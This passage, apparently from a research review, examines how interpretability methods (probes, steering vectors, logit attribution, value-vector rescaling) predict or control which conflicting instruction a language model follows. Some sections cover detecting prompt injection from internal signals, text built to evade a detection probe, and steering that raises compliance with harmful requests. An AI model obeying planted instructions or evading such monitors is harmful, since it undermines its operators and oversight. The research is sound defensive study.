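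The baseline only adds up the effects of its inputs, so it misses a preference for English over Spanish. A lookup table of the usual outcome for each of the 2,050 combinations of conflict, placement and wording would capture that preference. The baseline also has no information about the task. For example, a model might follow a request for bullet points when the question asks for tips on saving money, but not when it asks for an explanation of photosynthesis.

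Other studies have used richer descriptions of the text. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which uses activations to predict later events in a story, compares its probes with classifiers trained on 3,072-dimensional text embeddings. A probe counts as better only if it beats both of the main text classifiers. Even then, the paper claims only an advantage over those classifiers, since the text may contain information they miss. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene or stay silent, probes beat a word-frequency classifier only modestly before the model reasoned, and by much more afterwards. This suggests that much of the decision formed during the reasoning.

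*Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) found a direction that predicted whether a model would comply with a single instruction. It worked on new tasks but not on new types of instruction, and it was more closely related to the phrasing of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task. A probe that predicts which conflicting instruction a model will follow could also depend on phrasing.

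A serious rival explanation is that the probe detects the first word of the coming reply, since the final layer converts the activation at the last prompt token directly into scores for that word. In some conflicts, the first word shows which instruction won. A reply that starts with "Hello" has followed one of the instructions, and one that starts with a curly bracket is probably JSON. The covariance-corrected probe peaks at layer 26, which is close enough to the output for information about the first word to be present.

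*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows how to test this. Kazei asked small models factual questions that they often couldn't answer, and trained probes on activations at the last prompt token to predict whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. He compared each probe with the strongest of four classifiers that had no access to the activations. The probe was more accurate by 7.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B, but in Llama 3.2 3B the gain of 2.2 points was within the noise.

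Kazei then converted the Qwen probe's direction into token scores. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", because almost every refusal began with "As of my knowledge cutoff". So the probe had largely learned to predict the reply's first word. Steering confirmed that predicting this word was different from detecting a decision to refuse. Strong enough steering made every reply that had been a wrong answer begin like a refusal, but only about 30% became refusals. The rest went on to answer the question. Writing the opening words into the reply, without changing the activations, produced about the same share of refusals.

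However, activations at the end of a prompt can contain information about more than the first word of the response. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined properties that the first word can't determine, such as which animal appears in a story or which option the model picks after explaining its reasoning. In models including Llama-3-8B, small neural networks trained on the prompt's activations predicted these properties better than random guessing. Since the comparison was with guessing, part of that success may again come from information in the prompt.

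### Controls that would tell them apart

A test of the prompt-description account would hold the conflict, placement and wording fixed and vary only the task. In the English-Spanish conflict, for example, a researcher could take 50 plainly worded prompts that put the English instruction in the system message, and check whether the probe predicts which replies will be in English. A probe that had learned only the usual outcome for this combination would do no better than chance. A text classifier trained on the same tasks would show whether any success above chance came from the topic of the question.

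Testing the first-word account requires changing how the reply begins. Suppose the probe predicts that the pirate will answer in English. The researcher could start the reply with "La mer", do the same on prompts where the probe predicts French, and let the model continue. If it stays in French equally often in both cases, the probe's prediction concerned only the first words. If it switches to English more often when the probe predicted English, the activation contained information about the rest of the reply. Conflicts over tense or the use of a keyword allow a simpler test, because replies that obey either instruction can begin with the same word.

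A probe that passed both tests would be reading something much closer to a decision. But a decision also depends on the prompt, so a good enough text classifier could in principle predict it too. To show that the model uses what the probe reads, a researcher would have to change the activation while keeping the prompt fixed.

Random sampling of the model's words also limits what any such probe can predict. The same prompt can lead to an English reply one time and a French one the next. The activation at the last prompt token is the same in both cases, so a probe can estimate the probability of each outcome but can't predict which one will occur.

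### Why a model that obeys the user carries the signal

Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in only 10% of conflicts, yet probes were most accurate on this model. Both can be true because a probe needs examples of each outcome but not an even split. At that rate, the 102,500 conflict prompts give about 10,000 replies that followed the system instruction, and a probe can learn to tell them from the rest if they differ systematically.

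Such a difference can exist even in a model that ignores the system message. Suppose that in 8 of the 41 conflicts the model always writes the same way, whichever message asks for it, and that it obeys the user in the other 33. In each of the 8, the system message wins in one placement and loses in the other, so its overall win rate is 0.5 × 8/41, or about 0.10. The conflict and the placement together fully determine the outcome. In this invented case the baseline would have scored about 0.95 instead of 0.80, so the real pattern must be less regular, but the same kind of preference could explain part of it.

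Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained their probes on labels for which instruction the reply obeyed, so when the reply follows the user, an accurate probe predicts that it will. The probes therefore don't support their suggestion that the hierarchy can be readable inside a model even when the reply violates it. To support it, a researcher would have to train a probe on which instruction ranks higher, using prompts that vary rank independently of wording and position, and show that the probe still identifies the system's instruction when the reply follows the user.

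The low base rate also matters when using such a probe as an alarm. Suppose the Llama probe is right 97% of the time on each outcome, and the model faces 1,000 conflicts, of which the system wins 100. The probe correctly predicts 97 of those wins, but it also predicts a system win in 27 of the 900 conflicts that the user wins. Its predictions of a system win are therefore right only 78% of the time, although it is nearly always right when it predicts that the model will break the system's rule.

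## Steering the outcome of a conflict

Steering can test whether the directions that predict the outcome of a conflict also control it. Steering with a direction that represents "the system wins" should make the model write English when the system message asks for English, and French when it asks for French. A direction that only makes the model more likely to write English would pass only the English case.

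### A vector built from two kinds of prompt

Llama-3.1-8B obeys majority opinion more readily than it obeys the system message, and Zeng tried to carry that obedience over to system-user conflicts. The steering vector was

v = μ_majority − μ_system

where μ_majority is the average activation for majority-minority prompts and μ_system the average for system-user prompts. Both came from the feed-forward output of layer 12 at the last prompt token. Zeng added the vector to new system-user prompts, with a random vector of the same length as a control.

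In one prompt, the question was the capital of China, the system instruction was to answer in fewer than 5 words, and the user instruction was to use at least 30. Stronger steering shortened the answer, in line with the system instruction. When Zeng swapped the two instructions, steering shortened the answer again, now in line with the user instruction. The same thing happened when one instruction was to use the word "like" at least ten times and the other was to use it fewer than twice. At strength 8, the reply contained "like" 20 times when the system instruction was to use it often, and 339 times when the system instruction was to use it rarely.

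In a language conflict similar to the pirate case, the system prompt required French and the user demanded English. Without steering, the model apologised in English and then wrote the blog post in French. With weak steering, it apologised in English and offered to write the post but didn't write it.

Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of role. A simpler description is that it pushes the output towards one style, such as short answers or repeated use of "like", whichever side asked for it. The evidence is a few example prompts, and strong steering also made the text incoherent. In the first version of the word-count test, the random vector also shortened the answer.

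The way Zeng built the vector explains much of this. Leaving aside replies that obey neither side, the average activation for one kind of prompt is s + p·o. Here s is the average when the lower-ranked side wins, o is the change in that average when the higher-ranked side wins instead, and p is how often that happens. The steering vector is therefore

v = (s_majority − s_system) + p_majority·o_majority − p_system·o_system

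The first term is the difference between the two kinds of prompt, including their layout and phrases such as "Over 90% of professionals". Only o_system represents the model following the system instruction over the user's, and it has a minus sign and a weight of about 0.1. The vector could still have worked if o_majority pointed the same way as o_system, but Zeng's probes suggested that it does not. A more suitable vector would come from comparing system-user prompts where the model followed the system instruction with those where it followed the user's.

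### Averaging four probes

Balp-Straffon and colleagues made that comparison in the same model, using four conflicts from their benchmark: JSON against plain English, bullets against numbers, past tense against present, and "Hello" against "Greetings". For each conflict, they trained a logistic regression probe at layer 12 to predict whether the reply would follow the system or the user instruction. They then averaged the four probe directions, rescaled the result to length 1 and added it to the residual stream while the model wrote. Each setting produced 768 replies, 96 for each conflict and placement.

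| Direction added at layer 12 | Strength | System compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.132 |
| A single conflict's probe | 5 | 0.11–0.26 |
| Average of the four probes | 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four probes | 7 | 0.530 |
| Covariance-corrected direction | – | 0.156 |

Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran the single probes at strength 5, so the fair comparison is with the averaged probe's score at that strength, 0.395. That is still much higher than any single probe's score. The JSON probe alone scored 0.113, slightly below the unsteered model.

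Averaging may help because the probes share a component that means "the system wins", to which each probe adds a part specific to JSON, lists and so on. Suppose the shared and specific parts have equal length, and the specific parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. The shared part then makes up half of each probe's squared length, but 80% of the squared length of the average of four probes, because averaging shrinks the specific parts but not the shared one.

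But the average could also work if the probes had no shared part. The average of four perpendicular probes is at 60 degrees to each of them, so steering with it at strength 7 adds 3.5 along each probe. Each conflict would then respond to its own probe. A single probe would look weak because the test includes three conflicts it was not trained on. Averaging three probes and using the result to steer the fourth conflict would distinguish the two explanations. Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered only the four conflicts used to train the probes, and they name the full set of 41 as a next step.

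### Which replies count

Strong steering can break a model's output, and a program that checks for bullets or tenses may accept the broken text. In one setting, steering with the direction from a probe trained on all the conflicts together gave a compliance rate of 0.276, but 98.3% of the replies were repetition loops. The checkers counted about 212 of the 768 replies as following the system instruction, although at most 13 of the 768 were not loops.

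Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore labelled the quality of every reply with fixed rules and counted only the genuine ones:

genuine compliance = genuine replies that obey the system / all genuine replies

All the compliance rates in the table above use this measure, but steering also changes which replies it counts. Suppose 13 of 100 replies obey the system, and steering turns 50 of the others into loops, which are filtered out. Genuine compliance then rises from 13% to 26%, even though no more replies obey the system than before. For this effect alone to produce the rise from 0.132 to 0.530, about three quarters of the replies would have to break. Balp-Straffon and colleagues report severe repetition only near strength 10, so the filter is unlikely to explain most of the rise at strength 7.

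The filter also misses fluent text that satisfies a checker for the wrong reason. In one example, the system instruction was to use the present tense, while the user asked for advice on saving money in the past tense. The steered model listed things the reader "will not be able to" do. This reply was in the future tense, but the tense checker counted it as following the system instruction.

### Two cases that did not move

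The overall figure of 0.530 hides large differences between conflicts, and between the two placements of the same conflict.

| System asks for | User asks for | Genuine compliance at strength 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bullets | Numbers | 0.97 |
| Numbers | Bullets | Above 0.65 |
| "Greetings" | "Hello" | 0.67 |
| "Hello" | "Greetings" | Above 0.65 |
| Present tense | Past tense | 0.95 |
| Past tense | Present tense | Did not move |
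| Plain English | JSON | 0.85 |
| JSON | Plain English | Did not move |

Steering worked for the lists and the greetings in both placements of the conflicting instructions. The same vector led to bullets when the system prompt specified bullets and to numbers when it specified numbers, which a push towards one style could not do. This is the best evidence so far that a direction can affect which instruction the model follows.

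The other two conflicts look more like Zeng's result. Steering moved replies towards plain English and away from the past tense, so it increased compliance with the system instruction only where that instruction called for those things. The paper's opening diagram shows steering making the model produce valid JSON, as the system instruction requires, but the JSON case was one of the two that did not respond to steering. Balp-Straffon and colleagues regard these cases as a limit of this particular direction. The checker's error also makes the 0.95 for the present tense doubtful.

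A plain average of the eight rates would be at least 0.59, but the reported figure is 0.530. That figure pools all genuine replies, so the quality filter must have removed more replies from the cases that responded than from the two that did not. The published rates imply that the filter removed more than a tenth of all replies at this strength.

Steering in the opposite direction should strengthen the user's side, but the only evidence is a single example. The user asked for JSON, and the steered model produced a more elaborate JSON object than it had without steering. It also put an English sentence before the object, so the reply would fail the benchmark's JSON test.

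The experiment lacked a control with random vectors. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steering with a random direction lowered the rate of the targeted kind of story event by about 7 percentage points at one strength and 8 at another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used three controls for mean-difference steering: random vectors of equal length, vectors from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disrupted unrelated prompts as much as the real vectors did. The real vectors had an average effect of 0.124 on that study's scale, while the controls had effects near zero. Controls like these would make the greetings and lists stronger evidence.

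### Why the best probe steers badly

On these four conflicts at layer 12, the covariance-corrected direction separated the outcomes best, but steering with it gave only 0.156 and introduced refusals and repetition. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap between separation and steering for truthfulness and sentiment. It appeared in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and property they tested, so an unlucky choice of layer can't explain their result.

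Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give a reason for the gap. They studied least-squares probes, which for two classes give the same direction as the covariance correction. Along each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ)

where cov is the component's covariance with the property, σ² is its variance, and λ is the constant that restrains the correction. Dividing by the variance magnifies components that hardly vary.

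Suppose two components are unrelated to the outcome and have variances of 1 and 0.0001. In 10,000 examples, chance gives them covariances of about 0.01 and 0.0001 with an outcome whose variance is 1. With λ at zero, their weights are 0.01 and 1, so the second component gets 100 times the weight of the first. Setting λ to 0.01 makes the weights about equal. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used 0.000001, which would leave the second weight at 0.99.

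Emneby and colleagues tested the effect on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. They took one person's activation, swapped in another person's component along a chosen direction, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match the second person's. The unregularised probe decoded the years best on the data used to fit it, but swapping along its direction left the squared error at 13.7, the same as making no change. Swapping along a regularised probe's direction lowered the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a direction the researchers optimised for the intervention itself.

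Those swaps kept each component within its natural range. Balp-Straffon and colleagues instead added vectors of a chosen length. If their covariance-corrected direction puts most of its weight on components that normally vary little, adding such a vector would push activations far outside their usual range, which would be consistent with the refusals and repetition.

Sadeghi and Becker's best probes worked well on new examples but still steered truthfulness poorly, so overfitting isn't the whole reason that probes steer badly. Sadeghi and Becker could locate the range of directions that steered best by assuming that a push changes behaviour only through its component along the mean difference. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared linear-probe and mean-difference directions of equal length in Llama-3.1-70B. The probe separated two kinds of heading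 perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, while the mean difference scored 0.945. But when the researchers steered the model to use its tools less, average tool use was 0.235 with the mean difference and 1.235 with the probe.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues didn't steer with the mean difference. It was their least accurate probe, but it may steer better than the average that reached 0.530. The probe trained on all the conflicts together had a direction close to the four-probe average by cosine similarity but steered much less well, so a high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee a similar effect.

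A single direction can control the outcome of some conflicts well. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studied questions where the prompt contradicts what a model has memorised. The researchers trained models to answer from either source as instructed, then found a one-dimensional subspace in a single layer that controlled which source the models used. The same subspace also worked in base and instruction-tuned models of the same family that had not had this training. The choice in this study is always between the prompt and memory, whereas following the system prompt over the user can mean using bullets in one case and writing in French in another.

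### Tracing the first word back to an instruction

Direct logit attribution estimates how much each token in the prompt contributed to the score of the first word in the reply, without searching for an outcome direction.

The score of a word y is r·h, where h is the final activation and r is the word's vector. Because h is a sum of what the layers added, the score is a sum too. An attention head takes a value vector v_t from each earlier token t, which carries the information that the token offers, and weights it by the attention a_t. Ignoring the rescaling that the model applies before it computes the scores, token t contributes

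c_t = a_t (r · W v_t)

through that head, where W is the matrix that converts the head's output into an addition to the residual stream. Adding up c_t over all heads and layers gives C_A for the tokens of the higher-ranked instruction and C_B for those of the lower-ranked one. If the pirate's first word is "La", the French request might contribute 3 to its score and the English rule −1.

Zeng turned these totals into shares:

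S_A = C_A / (C_A + C_B) and S_B = C_B / (C_A + C_B)

In the example, S_A is −0.5 and S_B is 1.5. Zeng counted a conflict as detected when the two scores had opposite signs, and as a win for the higher-ranked side when S_A was positive and S_B was negative.

| Kind of conflict | S_A at least S_B (%) | Conflict detected (%) | Higher-ranked side wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System against user | 6.52 | 25.61 | 10.92 |
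| Majority against minority | 71.01 | 16.42 | 71.74 |

The last column must give wins as a percentage of detected conflicts, although Zeng describes every column as a percentage of all prompts. A win requires opposite signs, so wins can't make up 71.74% of all prompts when only 16.42% have opposite signs. Wins can't make up 10.92% of all prompts in the first row either, because a win also requires S_A to be above S_B, which is true of only 6.52% of prompts. On this reading, the higher-ranked side won a detected conflict in about 2.8% of all system-user prompts and 11.8% of majority-minority prompts.

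The larger share can also belong to the instruction that contributed less. Suppose the English rule contributes 1 to the first word and the French request contributes −3. The total is −2, so S_A is −0.5 and S_B is 1.5, as before, although the English rule now supports the word and the French request opposes it. Comparing C_A with C_B directly would avoid this error. How often it affected Zeng's figures depends on how many prompts had a negative total.

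Zeng takes the 25.61% as evidence that the model detects system-user conflicts more than social ones but fails to resolve them. But opposite signs can occur without the model detecting a conflict. The tokens of an instruction to write in English will lower the score of a French word, even if no part of the model compares the two instructions. The two sources also overlap, because attention has already carried information from the system message into the vectors of the user's tokens.

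Attribution also measures only the direct path from a head to the output. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) examined a head in a four-layer model. Later heads erased most of its output, but the method still credited it with favouring "bottom" over "top" in a sentence about a cupboard. The head received about the same credit when the researchers fed it unrelated text, so the credit didn't reflect any use of the sentence. They recommend also replacing activations and measuring the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) adds that direct attribution misses components that act only through later ones and gives too much credit to late layers.

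### Rescaling the value vectors

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, used attribution to decide where to intervene. Their method, V-Steer, changes the value vectors that a model stores for the prompt and reuses while it writes. It works as follows:

1. Run the model once over the prompt, and save the value vectors, the attention weights and the most likely first word.
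2. For each head, add up the contributions of the privileged instruction A and the competing instruction B to that word.
3. Select the heads where B contributes more than A by some margin.
4. In those heads, multiply the stored value vectors of A's tokens by 3.5 and those of B's tokens by 0.25.
5. Generate the reply from the edited store.

Suppose a selected head gives the English rule a total attention weight of 0.1 and the French request 0.6. Multiplying a value vector by some factor has the same effect on the head's output as multiplying its attention weight by that factor. If the English rule's value vectors are multiplied by 3.5 and the French request's by 0.25, the effective weights become 0.35 and 0.15, so the English rule now has more influence than the French request.

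Zeng and colleagues tested V-Steer on the conflicts from *Control Illusion*. The table shows the percentage of replies to prompts with short, simple instructions that followed the system's constraint.

| Model | Unsteered | V-Steer | Unsteered, task in both messages | V-Steer, task in both messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 83.5 | 6.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1 | 74.2 | 9.1 | 73.8 |
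| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2 | 83.2 | 4.9 | 92.0 |

These gains are far larger than those from adding a vector, and they cover every type of constraint in the benchmark. Telling the model in the system message that it must always follow the constraint raised compliance to at most 32%.

The result depended on which heads were edited. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing a random half of the heads gave 58.6%, and editing only the heads that attribution had not selected gave 5.4%, slightly below the unsteered model. The selected heads therefore have most of the influence on how these conflicts are resolved. Editing every head worked as well as editing only the selected ones, at 83.9%, but produced 14 times as many repetitive replies (0.29% compared with 0.02%).

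V-Steer was less effective on IHEval, a broader benchmark that includes conversation history and tool outputs. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 11.4% to 38.3%, and to 47.6% when combined with a written reminder of the instruction hierarchy. On instructions injected into tool outputs, the score stayed at zero with V-Steer alone and reached 11.0% with the reminder.

### Who decides which instruction has authority

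V-Steer relies on information from outside the model about which instruction should win. On *Control Illusion*, the researchers' program finds the two constraints by matching their text and marks the system's constraint as A. A simpler version, which marks the whole system message as A and the whole user message as B, did almost as well in most settings.

The same operation can favour either side of a conflict, depending on the labels. In the social conflicts, Zeng and colleagues reversed the labels to counteract the model's deference to rank, boosting the intern's line and suppressing the CEO's. Obedience to the CEO in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 42.1% to 14.9%, and obedience to the majority fell from 44.3% to 13.0%.

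V-Steer could therefore work even in a model that has no representation of authority. It requires only that the value vectors carry the content of each instruction and that later computation responds to the size of those vectors. A model that treated the English rule and the French request as equals would also write English if someone made the rule 14 times stronger relative to the request.

An automatic variant uses the model's own attention patterns to find the competing instructions, but still relies on the chat template to rank them. It groups the heads in one layer by where they attend, and treats the two stretches of text that the groups focus on as the competing instructions. It then boosts the stretch that overlaps more with the system message. On the simplest prompts, this reached 34.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 82.9% when the program marked whole messages. So the attention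 patterns gave only a rough idea of where the conflict lay.

Other methods that strengthen marked text have the same limitation. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare et al., 2025) adds a constant B to the attention scores of an instruction's tokens in every head, which multiplies their weights by e^B before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. A strong boost therefore takes attention away from the rest of the prompt, including details the model needs for the task. V-Steer, by contrast, leaves the contributions of other tokens in the edited layer unchanged. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, a related form of attention steering reached 58 to 79% on *Control Illusion* and made generation 2.4 times slower, while V-Steer added about 1% to the time per token.

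### The three interventions compared

| Intervention | What it assumes | What it costs | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng's difference between prompt kinds | Obedience to a majority and to the system share a direction | Two averages; incoherent text at high strength | The vector changes style, in a few examples |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues' average of four probes | Probes from different conflicts add up to a useful direction | Labelled replies for each conflict; some broken or distorted replies | One vector can favour the system in both placements, for two of four conflicts |
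| V-Steer | Someone supplies the two instructions and their ranking | One extra calculation per prompt; some loss of general ability | The relative strength of the instructions' value vectors can decide the outcome |

The loss of general ability depends on how strongly V-Steer suppresses the user's text. When Zeng and colleagues applied the whole-message version to ordinary knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 57.6% because the method was weakening the question itself. Multiplying the user's value vectors by 0.75 instead of 0.25 kept accuracy at 64.2% and still raised compliance in conflicts from 6.8% to 60.6%. When the two messages agreed, the standard version lowered the average IHEval score by 2 points and the scores on the two safety tasks by 7.5 and 8.6 points.

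V-Steer is the most effective of the three at keeping the pirate to English. The averaged probes have a smaller effect but are more informative about what the model represents, because the person applying the vector doesn't have to point out the system's instruction in each new prompt. In the list and greeting conflicts, something in the model had to connect the same vector with whichever instruction the system had given. That could be a representation of authority, or of which instruction came first, since the system message always precedes the user's.

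Putting both instructions in one user message, as the benchmark's control condition does, would help show whether the vector acts on the system role or on the order of the instructions. If the same vector still made the model follow the first instruction just as strongly, it would be acting on order.

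## Whether internal geometry predicts behaviour on new requests

Steering can show that a direction affects which instruction a model follows, but only by changing the model's activations. The company behind the pirate chatbot might prefer to read the activations without changing them and predict whether the next reply will be in English. A reading predicts behaviour in this strict sense only if it passes three tests.

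| Test | What it requires | What can go wrong in the pirate case |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The reading uses only activations from before the reply | The probe detects French words the model has already written |
| Baseline | The reading beats a classifier that sees only the text of the prompt | The probe detects that the prompt mentions French |
| Transfer | The reading works on kinds of request that played no part in fitting it | A probe fitted on language conflicts fails on conflicts over length |

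Neither set of outcome probes for instruction conflicts passes all three tests. Zeng's probes had no baseline, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probes did little or no better than chance on new categories of conflict.

A probe can score very high and still fail a baseline test. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a probe for planted instructions in agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The probe separated screens with planted instructions from clean ones with an AUC of 0.998. Against a scrambled control, its AUC was 0.489, no better than guessing, so it had probably learned what planted text looks like rather than what it means.

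### Role readings and compliance

Models follow instructions in untrusted text more often when they represent that text as user text. Ye and colleagues measured how strongly models did this in 1,000 trials and found that compliance rose from 2% in the lowest band of measurements to 70% in the highest.

These readings pass the timing test because they come from the prompt. They also transfer well. The role probes were trained only on tags around ordinary web pages, with no data on whether a model complied, so they can't have memorised which texts succeed.

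The baseline test is harder for role probes because they respond strongly to writing style. A text classifier that judged how closely a passage resembled a user's message might predict compliance just as well. So far, role readings have beaten only prompt length, which is a weak baseline. Compliance rises across bands, but this is a poor guide to single cases, since the model ignored the text 30% of the time even in the highest band.

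### Five signals on the same prompts

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five internal signals on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Every prompt contained a trusted task, such as summarising a document, and a separate field of external text. For each model, 2,000 prompts had an instruction planted in that field, and 1,000 harmless controls had the same layout without one. Judge models found that Qwen carried out the planted instruction in 800 replies and Gemma in 569.

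The attention signal measures how far the last prompt token attends to the external text instead of the trusted task:

score = 1 − average of A_task / (A_task + A_external)

A_task and A_external are the attention weights on the task text and the external text, and the average covers 19 selected heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma. The role reading is the average Systemness of the external text. The presence probe is a linear classifier at the last prompt token, trained to distinguish prompts with a planted instruction from clean ones.

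The exposure probe comes from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It also reads the last token before the reply, but it was trained on records of agents using tools, labelled by whether the latest tool result contained a planted instruction. The concept readout translates activations into words the model may be about to use and checks for words such as "fake" and "injection". This readout relies partly on the first 20 tokens of the reply, so it fails the timing test.

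The table gives the AUROC for telling each group of prompts from the harmless controls.

| Signal | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, ignored | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shift | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role reading | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Presence probe | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Concept readout | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

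In both models, attention shifts and role readings stood out more when the model obeyed the planted instruction, while the presence probe and the concept readout stood out more when it ignored the instruction. The researchers did not fit any of the signals to outcomes. They chose the attention heads using only 30 ordinary sentences and 30 simple planted instructions, and the attention signal still transferred well to a much more varied set.

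The AUROCs compare planted instructions with controls, so they don't directly measure how well a signal separates obeyed instructions from ignored ones. If every planted instruction scored above every control, both AUROCs would be 1, even if the signal also ranked every obeyed instruction above every ignored one. The average scores in Qwen are more direct evidence. The attention score averaged 0.808 for obeyed instructions and 0.475 for ignored ones, while the presence probe averaged 0.594 for obeyed instructions and 0.856 for ignored ones.

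Differences in wording could explain some of this. To get enough successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some instructions the models had ignored with reworded versions they obeyed. These account for 7% of the obeyed prompts in Qwen but 41% in Gemma, so a signal in Gemma might reflect the added wording. But the attention signal's AUROC was about 0.25 higher for obeyed prompts in both models, so the rewording is unlikely to be the main cause. Obeyed and ignored instructions could still differ in length or subject, and the comparison included no text-only classifier.

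The exposure probe complicates the pattern because it was trained to detect presence, yet it scored higher on obeyed instructions. It also read the same kind of position as the presence probe, so neither the training label nor the position alone can explain the split. The two probes had very different training data, which may have led them to pick up different features.

### Why noticing and obeying come apart

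Whether a model obeys a planted instruction depends on the rest of the prompt as well as the instruction itself. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) varied the developer's instruction while Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of texts. With the plainest wording, the model obeyed 178 of 500 planted instructions. When the developer's text repeated the task and added an explicit safety rule, the model obeyed none. A perfect detector of planted instructions would give the same answer for all 1,000 prompts, so it could not predict this difference.

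Qin and colleagues then trained two probes on the same measurements of how each attention head divided its attention between the developer's instruction and the data. They trained the first to detect whether a planted instruction was present, and the second to predict whether the model would obey it. Across six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the first probe detected planted instructions with an AUROC of 1.000. But its score predicted which of them the model would obey with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the second probe.

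The weights of the two probes were nearly perpendicular. In Qwen3-8B, the presence probe used about 10 heads per task and the outcome probe used 100 to 300. These differences are weaker evidence than the gap in AUROC, because the fitting method set most weights to zero and may keep only one of several heads that carry the same information. Two probes can therefore use different heads even if they detect overlapping signals.

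The outcome probe passes the timing test, and its predictions don't depend only on the developer's wording. With that wording fixed at its plainest, a defence built on the probe let through only 8 of the 178 instructions that the model would have obeyed, and blocked 12.4% of those the model would have resisted. The probe's predictions might still depend on the type of planted instruction, since the tests mixed several types.

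Transfer to new types of instruction is less certain. Qin and colleagues trained the presence probe on one type of planted instruction and tested it on others, and the AUROC stayed at 1.000. They didn't report the same test for the outcome probe. In one experiment with text optimised to evade the outcome probe, the probe caught 73.3% of obeyed instructions, down from 94.0%.

Dong and colleagues tested transfer more strictly, but their exposure probes detected whether a prompt contained a planted instruction, not what the model would do. In eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes generalised widely, reaching an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979 on task environments, types of planted instruction and system prompts that did not appear in training.

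The models often failed to act on a planted instruction's risk even when the exposure probe had detected the instruction. Gupta and Tembey cite results from 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read a planted instruction and the probe had detected it. In 47.0% of these turns, the model recognised the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, it didn't discuss the risk in its reasoning.

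The signal doesn't seem to come from chat training, since probes on the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.964 and 0.945. Dong and colleagues conclude that chat training doesn't reliably make the models act on this signal. When their probe detected a planted instruction, they started the model's reasoning with a short passage about the risk. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the share of planted instructions that succeeded from 47.2% to 2.9%. Adding the passage at every turn reduced it to 3.6%, but the model then completed only 54.3% of harmless tasks, compared with 69.1% when the passage was added only after a detection. The passage therefore produced most of the protection, and the probe mainly helped the model complete more harmless tasks.

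Gupta and Tembey's explanation for the presence probe's reversed scores is that a blatant instruction is easy to notice and reject, while a subtler one may leave a weaker trace but influence the reply more. Likewise, in the pirate case, a strong internal signal of conflict between the English rule and the French request might reveal little about which language the model will use.

### The user persona and refusal

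How a model represents the user can also affect how it treats a request. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues at Google studied this in *Who's asking?* (2024), mostly using Llama 2 13B. They built a steering vector for each of several user personas, such as a selfish or an altruistic person, and another for refusal. They added or subtracted each persona vector at layer 13 of 40 while the model responded to 100 harmful requests.

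Without steering, the model began to answer, or showed willingness to answer, 39% of the requests. Subtracting the selfish-user vector raised this to 52%. The vectors with the largest effects when subtracted tended to be the most similar to the refusal vector. The cosine similarity was 0.88 for the selfish persona, 0.76 for the power-seeking one and 0.74 for the unlawful one, compared with a mean of 0.59. Ghandeharioun and colleagues concluded that a vector's geometry could predict its effect on refusal.

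The prediction can be made before any request arrives, because the vectors already exist. But it predicts the average effect of an intervention across many requests, not the reply to a particular one. The main analysis also compared the cosines with effects the researchers had already measured, rather than forecasting the effect of a new persona.

The cosines may also be inflated. All the vectors came from yes-or-no questions, and vectors built from "yes" answers resembled each other whatever the questions were about. The refusal vector came from the same question format, which probably raised its similarity to every persona vector built the same way. The order of the personas is therefore more informative than a figure such as 0.88.

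Zhong found a very different geometry for the persona the model itself plays. The cosine between the compliant persona and refusal directions was −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Both directions were nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, with cosines of at most 0.13 in absolute value. Yet steering along the persona direction affected refusal far more strongly than one would predict from the cosine. The studies used different models and different kinds of persona, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that no single rule links a cosine to an effect on behaviour.

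*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines individual prompts rather than average effects. It divides the user persona into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each with narrower categories, and reports that models encode these in coherent low-dimensional subspaces rather than along one general user direction. An activation's position along directions in these subspaces predicted whether the model would refuse a given prompt, and moving activations along them changed the model's picture of the user.

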